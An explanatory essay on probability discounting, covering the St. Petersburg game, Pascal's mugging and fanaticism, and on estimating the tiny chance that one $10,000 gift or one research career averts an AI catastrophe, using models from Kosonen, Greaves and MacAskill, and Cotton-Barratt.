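# Ignoring tiny probabilities: does one person's AI safety work still count?

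## What it means to ignore tiny probabilities, and why it matters for AI safety

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some level as zero when making a decision, however high the stakes. Mathematicians first argued about it in the early eighteenth century, over games of chance. It now matters to people deciding where to donate or what career to pursue, because some causes combine enormous stakes with a small chance that any one person's help changes the outcome. One such cause is AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing great harm.

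A donor with $10,000 can pay for malaria nets, which will almost surely save about two people, at a round figure of $5,000 per life. Or she can give to AI safety, where other people's work will go ahead with or without her and the result will almost surely be the same. There is still a very small chance that her gift helps prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or an outcome about as bad and irreversible. Her decision depends on how much weight she should give to a very small chance of doing a very large amount of good.

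### Expected value

People usually compare a safe option with a risky one by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2025) illustrates this with two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. Someone who goes by expected value gives to Charity B, even though the gift will probably save nobody.

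The same calculation works for the donor. Suppose a catastrophe would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and we don't count later generations. The nets have an expected value of two lives, so a gift to AI safety has a higher expected value if its chance of preventing the catastrophe is greater than 2 in 8 billion, or 1 in 4 billion. Longtermists, who hold that the value of our choices depends mainly on their effects on the far future, would also count everyone who might live later, which would make the break-even chance far lower. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) describes the longtermist argument that even a tiny probability of affecting the far future outweighs the near-term effects of our acts, because so many people may yet live.

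One argument for maximising expected value is that in the long run, over many gambles like Charity B's, the average result will very probably be close to the expected value. A foundation that took that gamble 1,000 separate times would succeed about ten times on average, with only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never succeeding. But the argument weakens as the probabilities shrink. Kosonen extends her series of charities to a Charity Z, which has one chance in 10<sup>26</sup> of saving 10<sup>27</sup> people. Its expected value is again 10 lives, yet a foundation that took this gamble a billion times would still have only one chance in 10<sup>17</sup> of saving anyone. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) concludes that the long-run argument holds only under assumptions about which gambles people will face, and that anyone who wants to maximise expected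 value in every case needs another argument. The main alternative derives the rule from conditions on rational preference, for example that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z.

### The St. Petersburg game

Charity Z is a modern example of an old problem. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a puzzle about dice to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort (the first letter in Bernoulli and Montmort (2013), *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*). Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, later simplified the puzzle by using a coin instead of a die. In the standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every flip.

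| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 |

Each row adds a dollar, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no upper limit. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite price for a single game. Yet the chance of winning no more than $4 is 3/4, and only one player in 512 wins more than $1,000. Nearly all the expected value comes from outcomes that players will almost certainly never see. If the game stopped after 20 flips, it would be worth $20. It would have to allow 40 flips to be worth $40, and the fortieth pays about $1.1 trillion with a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

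Cramer's own explanation was that extra money is less useful the more one already has. His version of the game starts with a prize of one coin, and he valued it at 13 coins by assuming that no sum above about 17 million coins would please him more than 17 million would. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this answer covers little besides money. One can restate the game with prizes that keep their full value however many a player already has. Lives are a natural candidate, since the thousandth person a charity saves matters as much as the first. Some theorists go further than Cramer and put a ceiling on value itself, so that no outcome, however good, counts for more than a fixed amount. Kosonen notes that if the ceiling is high enough, the troubling verdicts return.

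### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging raises the same kind of problem as the St. Petersburg game, but without an infinite sum. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for money in return for a vast reward, a promise that is almost certainly false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In his version, the stranger demands five dollars and threatens to otherwise use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits. Yudkowsky worried that because a few symbols can name such a number, a claim's stakes can grow much faster than its complexity, and hence much faster than its probability shrinks.

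The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), retold the case as a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. Pascal carries 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 10<sup>16</sup> = 100 happy days and Pascal would lose only one, so he hands it over.

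An obvious reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal makes this point early in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of bringing back 100 livres and far less of bringing back 20,000. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, raising the offer would never help the mugger. The topic page *Pascal’s mugging* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, lists a version of this reply that involves assigning a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>n</sup> to anyone having power over 10<sup>n</sup> people. The reply works only for someone who can justify lowering the probability that steeply.

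Anyone who hands over the wallet for Pascal's reasons is close to accepting fanaticism. This is the view that for any probability *p* above zero, however small, and any finite value *u*, there is some value *U* large enough that a chance *p* of getting *U*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *u* for certain. People who maximise expected value and set no ceiling on value must accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever *U* is larger than *u*/*p*.

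Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it sounds, as a case that Kosonen retells shows. A man has one year to live. The devil offers him ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. The man accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and continues, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of surviving. Had he stopped after ten, he would have had ten billion years with a probability of 0.99. To avoid the bad ending in principle, one has to say either that some trade was bad, although it barely lowered his chance of survival, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In defence of fanaticism*, would rather accept the fanatical conclusion.

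### Bernoulli's proposal

Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in a letter to Montmort in February 1714 that one must count cases of very small probability as nothing, even when they promise a great deal. He thought this applied to ordinary lotteries too, so that a ticket is worth less than an equal share of the prize money when there are a great many tickets and one or two very large prizes.

He worked the idea out in a reply to Cramer in 1728. A sensible person will not pay 20 coins for the game, he argued, because that person regards the loss as practically certain, and the pleasure to be had from millions of coins has nothing to do with it. In Cramer's version the prizes run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, so winning more than 20 coins means winning at least 32. The chance of that is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32. Someone who treats this chance as nothing should treat every chance of 1/32 or less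 as nothing, and the 16-coin prize, at exactly 1/32, drops out too. What remains is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 coins.

In a 1732 letter to his cousin Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus included the 16-coin prize and calculated an expected value of two and a half coins. Cramer was unpersuaded and replied that he could at least judge how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. The letters in Bernoulli and Montmort show that Nicolaus had already admitted this difficulty, and his proposal has faced it ever since.

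Philosophers also call the approach Nicolausian discounting, after him. The discounting threshold is the probability below which one ignores a possibility. In the simplest version, one assumes that outcomes below the threshold will not happen, then maximises expected value over the rest. Pascal keeps his wallet because the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is treated as zero, which makes the mugger's offer worth nothing. The rule is attractive because it gives the answer most people reach in the mugging and the St. Petersburg game, while leaving everyday choices, such as the one between Charity A and Charity B, unchanged. It also fits the way people live, since nobody plans a day around every remote accident.

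### Three quantities that people confuse

To apply such a rule, the donor has to know which probability to compare with the threshold. Arguments about AI risk involve at least three quantities, and people often cite the wrong one.

Baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the donor does nothing. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Relative risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that a contribution removes. Difference-making probability is the probability that a catastrophe happens without the contribution and does not happen with it. Multiplication links them. With Ord's figure, and a relative reduction of 1 in 10 million chosen purely for illustration:

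10% baseline risk × 1/10,000,000 relative reduction = 1/100,000,000 difference-making probability.

We can picture 100 million equally likely futures. Whatever the donor does, there is no catastrophe in 90 million of them and there is one in 9,999,999. In the one remaining future, her gift determines whether a catastrophe happens. If her gift could not itself cause a catastrophe, the product is also the absolute risk reduction, here 0.000001 percentage points.

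A 1 in 100 million chance of saving 8 billion people has an expected value of 80 lives, forty times that of the nets. But if the donor applies a threshold above 1 in 100 million to her chance of making a difference, the same gift is worth nothing and the nets are the better choice. If she instead applies that threshold to the baseline risk of 1 in 10, the catastrophe stays in her calculation.

### Whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging

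The donor's position clearly resembles Pascal's. Each is asked for a modest sum that will almost certainly achieve nothing, but the stakes are large enough to make up for the poor odds. In the title of a 2021 interview listed on the EA Forum's topic page, the science writer Tom Chivers calls AI a plausible existential risk and adds that "it feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging". Since Chivers accepts the danger, his unease must come from something other than doubt about the baseline risk. Kosonen, who thinks that longtermism still holds under probability discounting, concedes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that for many people the probability of making a difference may be below some reasonable thresholds.

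Many who reject the label point to the size of the risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, for example, is far higher than the odds of meeting a magician in an alley. That answers a critic who thinks an AI catastrophe wildly improbable, but it does not answer Chivers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) objects to this reply in the title of his post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe. A commenter on the copy of the post at LessWrong, another discussion site, points out that the inference is invalid without a further premise that connects a high risk to one person's chance of averting it.

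Other critics of the label address that chance directly. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2022) agrees that one should be wary of anyone who says the future is so vast that the probability hardly matters. But he thinks Pascalian worries are unlikely to apply to risks of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, or to risks a few orders of magnitude smaller or harder to reduce. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is still far larger than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The EA Forum's page likens AI safety work to voting, where each person has a small chance of deciding the result but few people think voters have been tricked. How well the comparison fits depends on how small the donor's chance is, which she can't work out from a 10% risk of catastrophe alone.

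She therefore has to start by estimating the probability that her gift makes a difference, and then check how much a higher or lower baseline risk would change it. Then she can choose a threshold and decide whether it applies to single outcomes, to the best and worst extremes, or to the one state of the world in which her gift decides the result. If her own probability is below the threshold, she has to ask whether she may add it to the probabilities of everyone else working toward the same end. She also has to ask whether she should trust a threshold rule at all.

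## Estimating the chance that one contribution prevents a catastrophe

Nobody can run an experiment to find the chance that a donor's gift prevents a catastrophe. The EA Forum post *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* notes that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world, each testing a different way of reducing the risk. People instead use simple models with guessed inputs. The models below put the chance that a $10,000 gift prevents an AI catastrophe between 1 in 10 billion and about 1 in 14 million. Most of that gap comes from the guesses, and little of it from the choice of model.

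### A share of a billion dollars

The simplest method is to estimate what a very large sum would achieve and credit the donor with her share of it. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) took the first step in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They had no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is, so they chose numbers they considered low. Experts at the time tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1% to 10%. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% risk over the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur.

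Kosonen applied these inputs to a gift of $10,000, which is one part in 100,000 of the billion:

0.1% baseline risk × 1% relative reduction = 1/100,000 for $1 billion

1/100,000 × ($10,000 ÷ $1 billion) = 1/10,000,000,000 for $10,000.

So the gift removes one ten-millionth of the baseline risk, and its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen's estimate for the same gift to pandemic prevention is 1 in 50 trillion, which is 5,000 times smaller.

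A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion people has an expected value of 0.8 lives, while the malaria nets save about two. With these numbers, even someone who maximises expected value would choose the nets, unless they also count people who are not yet born. Using a figure of 2.5 lives for the nets, Kosonen calculates that the AI safety gift does better if the expected number of people in the far future is above 25 billion, which she thinks is very likely.

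The inputs are conservative, and they date from when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. Open Philanthropy was then the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. Using Ord's 10% risk instead of 0.1% makes the answer a hundred times larger, 1 in 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill also consider a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.001% and thinks that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of it. For this sceptic, $10,000 has a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill find such numbers unreasonable, at least when combined with a fairly small future population, but they admit that the question is contentious.

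Crediting the donor with one part in 100,000 of the result assumes that impact is proportional to spending. Greaves and MacAskill call this assumption naive but approximately correct. Organisations that work on these risks accept gifts of any size, and returns probably diminish as spending grows, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. If every doubling of total spending achieves the same amount, and the field has already spent $1 billion, the first $10,000 of the next billion achieves 1.4 times as much as the average $10,000, and the last achieves 0.7 times as much. If the field has spent only $100 million, the first $10,000 of the next billion achieves about four times the average and the last about 0.4 times. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the 0.1% and the 1%.

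Increasing returns would be more of a problem for a small donor. If a project achieves nothing until it is fully funded, most small gifts to it seem to do nothing. The same worry applies to the catastrophe itself, because it either happens or doesn't.

### How a small gift can decide a yes-or-no outcome

Elections have the same structure, since one more vote either changes the winner or doesn't. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives *k*/*n* as a rule of thumb for the chance of casting the deciding vote, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* runs from 1 to 10 depending on how close people expect the election to be. With a million voters, the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

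The rule works because nobody knows beforehand how popular the candidates are. Suppose a million other people vote, and each independently supports the first candidate with a probability of exactly 51%. The first candidate is then almost certain to win by about 20,000 votes, and the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. If we instead have no idea of the candidate's support, and consider every level from 0% to 100% equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,000,001. If we know only that support lies between 45% and 55%, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

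Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applies similar reasoning to research. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that it stays unsolved until people have put *D* worth of resources into it, when it is completely solved. Nobody knows *D*, so nobody can say exactly which dollar will make the difference, but every extra dollar adds a little to the chance of success. If everyone else contributes a total of *R* and a donor adds *x*, her gift decides the result only if *D* is more than *R* and no more than *R* + *x*.

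The same reasoning applies to projects that need their full budget. A charity cannot hire one-twentieth of a researcher who costs $200,000 a year. But if a donor has no idea how far the charity's other income falls short of the next salary, her $10,000 has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing it. The expected result is one-twentieth of a researcher-year, as if the charity could buy research by the hour.

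The donor's money can also matter by making a solution arrive sooner. Cotton-Barratt calculates that an extra dollar brings a solution forward by the time it takes the field to spend a dollar. In a field that spends $200 million a year, $10,000 speeds up the solution by 1/20,000 of a year, or about 26 minutes. In his example, nuclear fusion, an earlier solution lets people benefit for longer. In AI safety, the 26 minutes matter only if the solution would otherwise come just too late to stop a dangerous system.

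This reasoning depends on uncertainty about how hard AI safety is. Someone confident that it is so hard that no realistic effort will succeed, or so easy that companies will manage it without charity, is like the voter who knows that support stands at 51%. Someone with that confidence should put the donor's chance far below what the next formula gives.

### When nobody knows how much work is needed

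Cotton-Barratt's model puts a number on this uncertainty for one-off problems whose difficulty, *D*, we can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that a problem qualifies if we think no range from *X* to 10*X* has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*. The simplest assumption that fits is that *D* lies between a lowest plausible value *L* and a highest plausible value *H*, and that every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. This is a log-uniform distribution.

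With total resources *R*, the chance that people have done enough is

ln(*R*/*L*) ÷ ln(*H*/*L*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding *x* raises this chance by ln(1 + *x*/*R*) ÷ ln(*H*/*L*). When *x* is small compared with *R*, that is very close to

*x* ÷ (*R* × ln(*H*/*L*)).

Suppose that AI safety might need as little as $1 million or as much as $1 trillion, so that *H*/*L* is one million and its logarithm is 13.8. Each factor of ten then has a 1 in 6 chance of containing *D*, which passes Cotton-Barratt's test. If other people's spending comes to $1 billion, a gift of $10,000 adds

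$10,000 ÷ ($1 billion × 13.8) = about 7 in 10 million.

This is the chance that the gift completes the work, but the completed work might not prevent a catastrophe. Advanced AI might turn out to be safe without it, or a developer might ignore the solution and cause a catastrophe anyway. If we assume, purely for illustration, that work of this kind has a 10% chance of deciding the outcome, the chance that the gift prevents a catastrophe is 7 in 100 million, or about 1 in 14 million.

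That is roughly 700 times the 1 in 10 billion from the first method. A factor of 100 comes from using 10% where Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1%. The remaining factor of seven comes from the formula's assumption that spending reduces the danger at a marginal rate of about 7% per billion dollars, where they assumed 1%. With the same inputs, the two methods would give nearly the same answer.

Making the range of possible difficulties a billion times wider only cuts the gift's chance of completing the work to a quarter, from about 14 in 10 million when *H*/*L* is a thousand to about 4 in 10 million when it is a trillion. The EA Forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar observation. If each doubling of effort is equally useful, the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources differs by only two or three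 orders of magnitude between the problems people usually consider. Total spending matters much more, because if *R* is ten times larger, the donor's chance is ten times smaller.

Cotton-Barratt also adjusts the formula for a problem that people have worked on without success. *D* must be larger than what they have already spent, so *R* replaces *L*. With $1 billion spent and $1 trillion as the upper limit, the gift's chance of completing the work doubles to about 14 in 10 million. But the adjustment assumes that people would have recognised success, which is doubtful for AI safety because a method that controls today's systems might fail on more powerful ones. The lower figure is therefore safer to use.

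The formula doesn't hold when we know more about the problem than it assumes. For instance, if some unavoidable piece of work costs $50 billion, the field has no chance of finishing after spending only $1 billion, however uncertain everything else is. We also have to reduce the result if the problem might have no solution.

There is some general support for treating returns as logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic for whole research fields as well as for single problems. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on diminishing returns to spending, reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. The post adds that mathematical convenience may explain such choices, so Open Philanthropy's default is weak evidence that returns to AI safety work are logarithmic.

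### What one career adds

People choosing a career can do the same calculation with researchers in place of dollars. The EA Forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one in a million probability of existential catastrophe. Even counting only the 8 billion people alive today, averting one microdoom would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The post presents three models, which it describes as extremely naive, and all of them assume a baseline risk above 20%.

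| Model | Assumptions | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 |
| Linear growth | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points | 10 |
| Unequal impact | The existing 350 people lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them have 90% of the impact | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |

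The first row uses the unknown-difficulty formula again. If the difficulty is anywhere from one person to 100,000 people, the workforce is 350, and there is a 20% chance that the work decides the outcome, the formula gives 20% ÷ (350 × 11.5), or about 50 in a million. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm the calculation in dollars.

The 286 in the last row is the average effect of the people already in the field, 10% divided by 350. Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, which is what one more person would add. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, another attempt at this estimate, raised this objection to dividing the field's total effect by its headcount. The first 500 people probably provide much more than half of what 1,000 people would. In the diminishing-returns model, the first 350 people together lower the risk by about 10 points,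 or roughly 290 microdooms each, but the next person adds only 49, so using the average would overstate that person's effect almost sixfold.

The same commenter suggested thinking in doublings of total effort, supposing that each one removed 5% to 10% of the risk. The 5% figure matches the earlier calculation almost exactly, because a log-uniform range with *H*/*L* of one million gives each doubling a 5% chance of success. Another reader replied that it is extraordinarily hard to know how returns change as effort grows. Even a brilliant researcher might achieve little alone but a great deal inside a good organisation, in which case returns would increase over some range.

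*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* advises newcomers who can't tell how good they will be to use the mean impact rather than the median. That is correct for a probability, because a small chance of being exceptional adds to one's overall chance of preventing a catastrophe. But in the unequal-impact model the mean is higher than the 90th-percentile figure of 269, so a newcomer who learns that they are good but not exceptional should switch to something closer to the median.

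The estimate also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Suppose the first choice for a research post would avert 49 microdooms over a career, and the second choice, who would do the work 80% as well, would avert about 39. If the second choice leaves the field when the first accepts, the first person's decision averts only about 10. If the second choice instead takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains almost a whole researcher, and the figure is close to 49. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* considers replaceability a smaller worry in AI safety than in most fields, because the field has so much room to grow, but says this could change if money became scarcer than good applicants. A newcomer can get some evidence by asking employers whether their last vacancy attracted several strong candidates or none.

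### What funders would pay

Another way to estimate the effect of money is to ask grantmakers what they would pay to reduce risk. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question on the EA Forum, asked readers what they would pay to remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk from any source, including AI. The person who asked was comfortable with about $100 million and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. Another reader thought $1 billion seemed reasonable. A much higher figure, $20 billion, came from an interview with a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

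| Price of a 0.01-point reduction | Chance that $10,000 buys at that price |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| $20 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

The $20 billion figure is a poor guide to AI safety. A commenter explained that it was for research into faster responses to new diseases, which Open Philanthropy used as a conservative benchmark and considered less cost-effective than work on AI risk. The other two figures fall between the results of the first two methods, but they provide little independent support for either. The person who posed the question said they got $100 million by working backwards from a project that people had recently become willing to fund. Another reader calculated a price by assuming that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, but warned that this was not the right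 way to do it.

The price someone would accept depends on how much money they have, how much they value the future, and how effective they think the work is. In 2022 the person who posed the question added that the estimates were off-the-cuff, and worried that people would base large decisions on them. The estimates are mainly useful to the donor for checking her own number. If she concludes that $10,000 buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, she is claiming a price a thousand times better than the best one these people had in mind.

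### A growing field

The published estimates date from when the field was much smaller. Open Philanthropy's $30 million a year was a figure for 2020, and the microdooms post used a workforce of 350. Both figures are out of date for a calculation made in 2026. Even a current count of the workforce would depend on who was included. One commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* counted most of the staff of Anthropic, an AI company, along with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. A stricter count would leave out company employees who mostly build products.

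The donor's chance is inversely proportional to *R*, so it halves when *R* doubles. The figures below use an *H*/*L* of one million, a 10% chance that the work decides the outcome for money, and the assumptions of the diminishing-returns model for careers.

| Size of the field | Chance for $10,000 | Size of the workforce | Microdooms for one more career |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 14 million | 350 | 49 |
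| $3 billion | 1 in 41 million | 1,000 | 17 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 140 million | 3,500 | 5 |

*R* should include everything people will have spent by the time the outcome is settled, not just what the field has spent so far, because later money could make the difference instead of the donor's gift. Suppose the field spends $200 million this year and its spending has always grown by 20% a year, for a total of $1.2 billion to date. If that growth continues and the critical moment comes in ten years, the total will be $7.4 billion, and her chance is about a sixth of what she would calculate from today's total. Her gift would then save about four minutes, instead of the 26 it would save at this year's rate of spending.

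A donor who expects dangerous systems soon should therefore count less future spending in *R*, which raises her chance of preventing a catastrophe. But her gift also has less time to become useful research. If she expects the danger in two years, she can't give full credit to a grant that trains students who will need five years.

Other donors may also react to her gift, which is the same problem as replaceability in a career. Cotton-Barratt expects extra money to leave other people's contributions unchanged in the very short term. In the medium term it might attract more money by showing that the area is worthwhile, and in the long term it might displace some, as other funders see that the best projects already have enough. If a large foundation would have paid for the same project next month, her $10,000 in effect funds the foundation's next choice, which may be nearly as good or may have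 nothing to do with AI. She can reduce this risk by looking for projects that large funders have turned down for reasons she disagrees with, or that are too small for them to assess.

### The chance of making things worse

Safety work can also cause harm, which the estimates so far leave out. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* listed several ways this could happen. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their own field, which may give decision-makers a false sense of security. Publishing an impressive result may reveal something dangerous. Fixing small failures may remove the warnings that would have led people to prevent a large one. Talking about powerful AI may persuade people to build it. The commenter quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who described the scientist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk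 was to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI progress. Berger did not claim that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

Safety work might also make a system reliable enough that a company releases it sooner or goes on to build a more powerful one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question safety work as a whole in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*

To include such effects, the donor needs two probabilities. One is her difference-making probability. The other is the chance that a catastrophe happens with her gift and would not have happened without it. The absolute risk reduction is the first minus the second. Suppose the first is 7 in 100 million. The second might be:

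| Chance of causing a catastrophe | Net reduction in risk | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 million | 7 in 100 million | 560 |
| 2 in 100 million | 5 in 100 million | 400 |
| 6 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 8 in 100 million | −1 in 100 million | −80 |

In the third row, her gift has 7 chances in 100 million of preventing a catastrophe and 6 in 100 million of causing one. That makes 13 chances in 100 million of changing whether a catastrophe happens, but a net benefit of only 1 in 100 million. A small change in either estimate could make the gift harmful on balance. Someone who ignores small probabilities could also misjudge the gift. If they set a threshold between 6 and 7 in 100 million and applied it to each chance separately, they would discard the harm and keep the whole benefit, making the gift look seven times as good as it is.

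A shorter way to do the calculation is to ask how likely the work is to help rather than harm, if it matters at all. Someone who says 90% should keep 80% of the original estimate, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and someone who says 60% should keep 20%. At 50% the estimate falls to zero, and below that the contribution does more harm than good on balance.

Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They separate this question from a more general worry that any act has unforeseeable effects. Even a shopping trip changes which people are born centuries later, and some of those people will do great good or great harm. We have no reason to expect such effects to favour one option over another, so they cancel in the calculation. Intended effects do not cancel in the same way, because a project designed to make AI safer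 is more likely to do so than a random act is.

This reply works against the general claim that the future is unpredictable. It is less convincing against a specific mechanism, such as companies using the research to build stronger systems, because that effect is foreseeable and points in one direction. It is also unclear how far to trust the field's own judgment. In *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, a discussion of risks of extreme suffering, one participant who had spent a lot of time on AI safety wrote that such people, including themselves, are probably biased towards believing the work does more good than harm.

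The donor has some control over this part of the estimate, because AI safety includes many kinds of work, from studying how systems fail to advising governments, and some kinds help people build more powerful systems more directly than others. Using a single figure for the whole field will therefore underrate some projects and overrate others.

### Ranges for two donors and a researcher

The table gives estimates for the $10,000 donor, a donor with $10 million, and someone who spends a career on AI safety research. To compare the career with the donations, we assume it lasts forty years and costs $150,000 a year, or $6 million in total. The first column of results uses Greaves and MacAskill's inputs. The other columns use the unknown-difficulty formula with a 10% chance that the work decides the outcome.

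| Contribution | Conservative inputs | Field reaches $10 billion | Field reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 gift | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 14 million |
| $10 million gift | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Research career | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The microdooms post gives a career a 1 in 20,000 chance with diminishing returns and 1 in 100,000 with linear growth, both for a workforce of 350. These figures agree fairly well with the right-hand side of the table, though they assume a higher baseline risk and the workforce size is out of date. Valuing a career at what it costs is also crude. A researcher may be worth much more than their salary if good people are scarcer than money, and much less if an equally good applicant was available.

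The donor with $10 million has a thousand times the small donor's chance. Unlike the small donor, she can also start an organisation or pay for a project that nobody else would consider. But other funders are more likely to notice a gift of that size and move their own money elsewhere. Kosonen thinks that even if a $10,000 donor cannot have a non-negligible effect, at least some individuals can through donations, and some might through direct work.

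The figures in the table do not account for the chance of doing harm. A donor who thinks her gift, if it matters at all, is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do harm should divide each figure by five. The net effect of her $10,000 is then equivalent to a chance of between 1 in 50 billion and 1 in 70 million of preventing a catastrophe.

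## How far a high risk of catastrophe changes the answer

The estimates so far used a baseline risk of 0.1% or 10%. People who defend AI safety work often cite a high risk when someone doubts that a single contribution matters. How much this strengthens their case depends on the size of the risk and on how much of it one person can remove.

### Whether a catastrophe is too unlikely to consider

A critic could apply a threshold to the catastrophe itself, arguing that existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should choose as though they were certain not to happen. Kosonen calls this the Low Risks Argument. If it works, nobody needs to estimate the effect of a gift to AI safety, because we should already ignore the risk the gift is meant to reduce.

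Kosonen replies that the argument needs a time limit, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. Over the next hundred years, she finds the total risk far too large to ignore. Ord puts it at 1 in 6, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Some individual risks are much smaller. Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is 1 in a million, and another estimate of extinction by asteroid is 1 in 15 billion, so someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold might well ignore asteroids. Kosonen thinks AI is different, because even Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious estimate of 0.1% is too high to ignore.

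Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on the period chosen. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 950 in any one year and 1 in 50,000 in any one week, so a rule applied only to the coming week might ignore it. Dividing a catastrophe into ever narrower outcomes can likewise put each one below the threshold. But the total risk over the century is still 10%, so a critic who divides it into weeks has not shown that the danger is small.

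### Recent estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

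Respondents to the general question estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this with two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The general question sets no deadline and covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so the median is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies this century.

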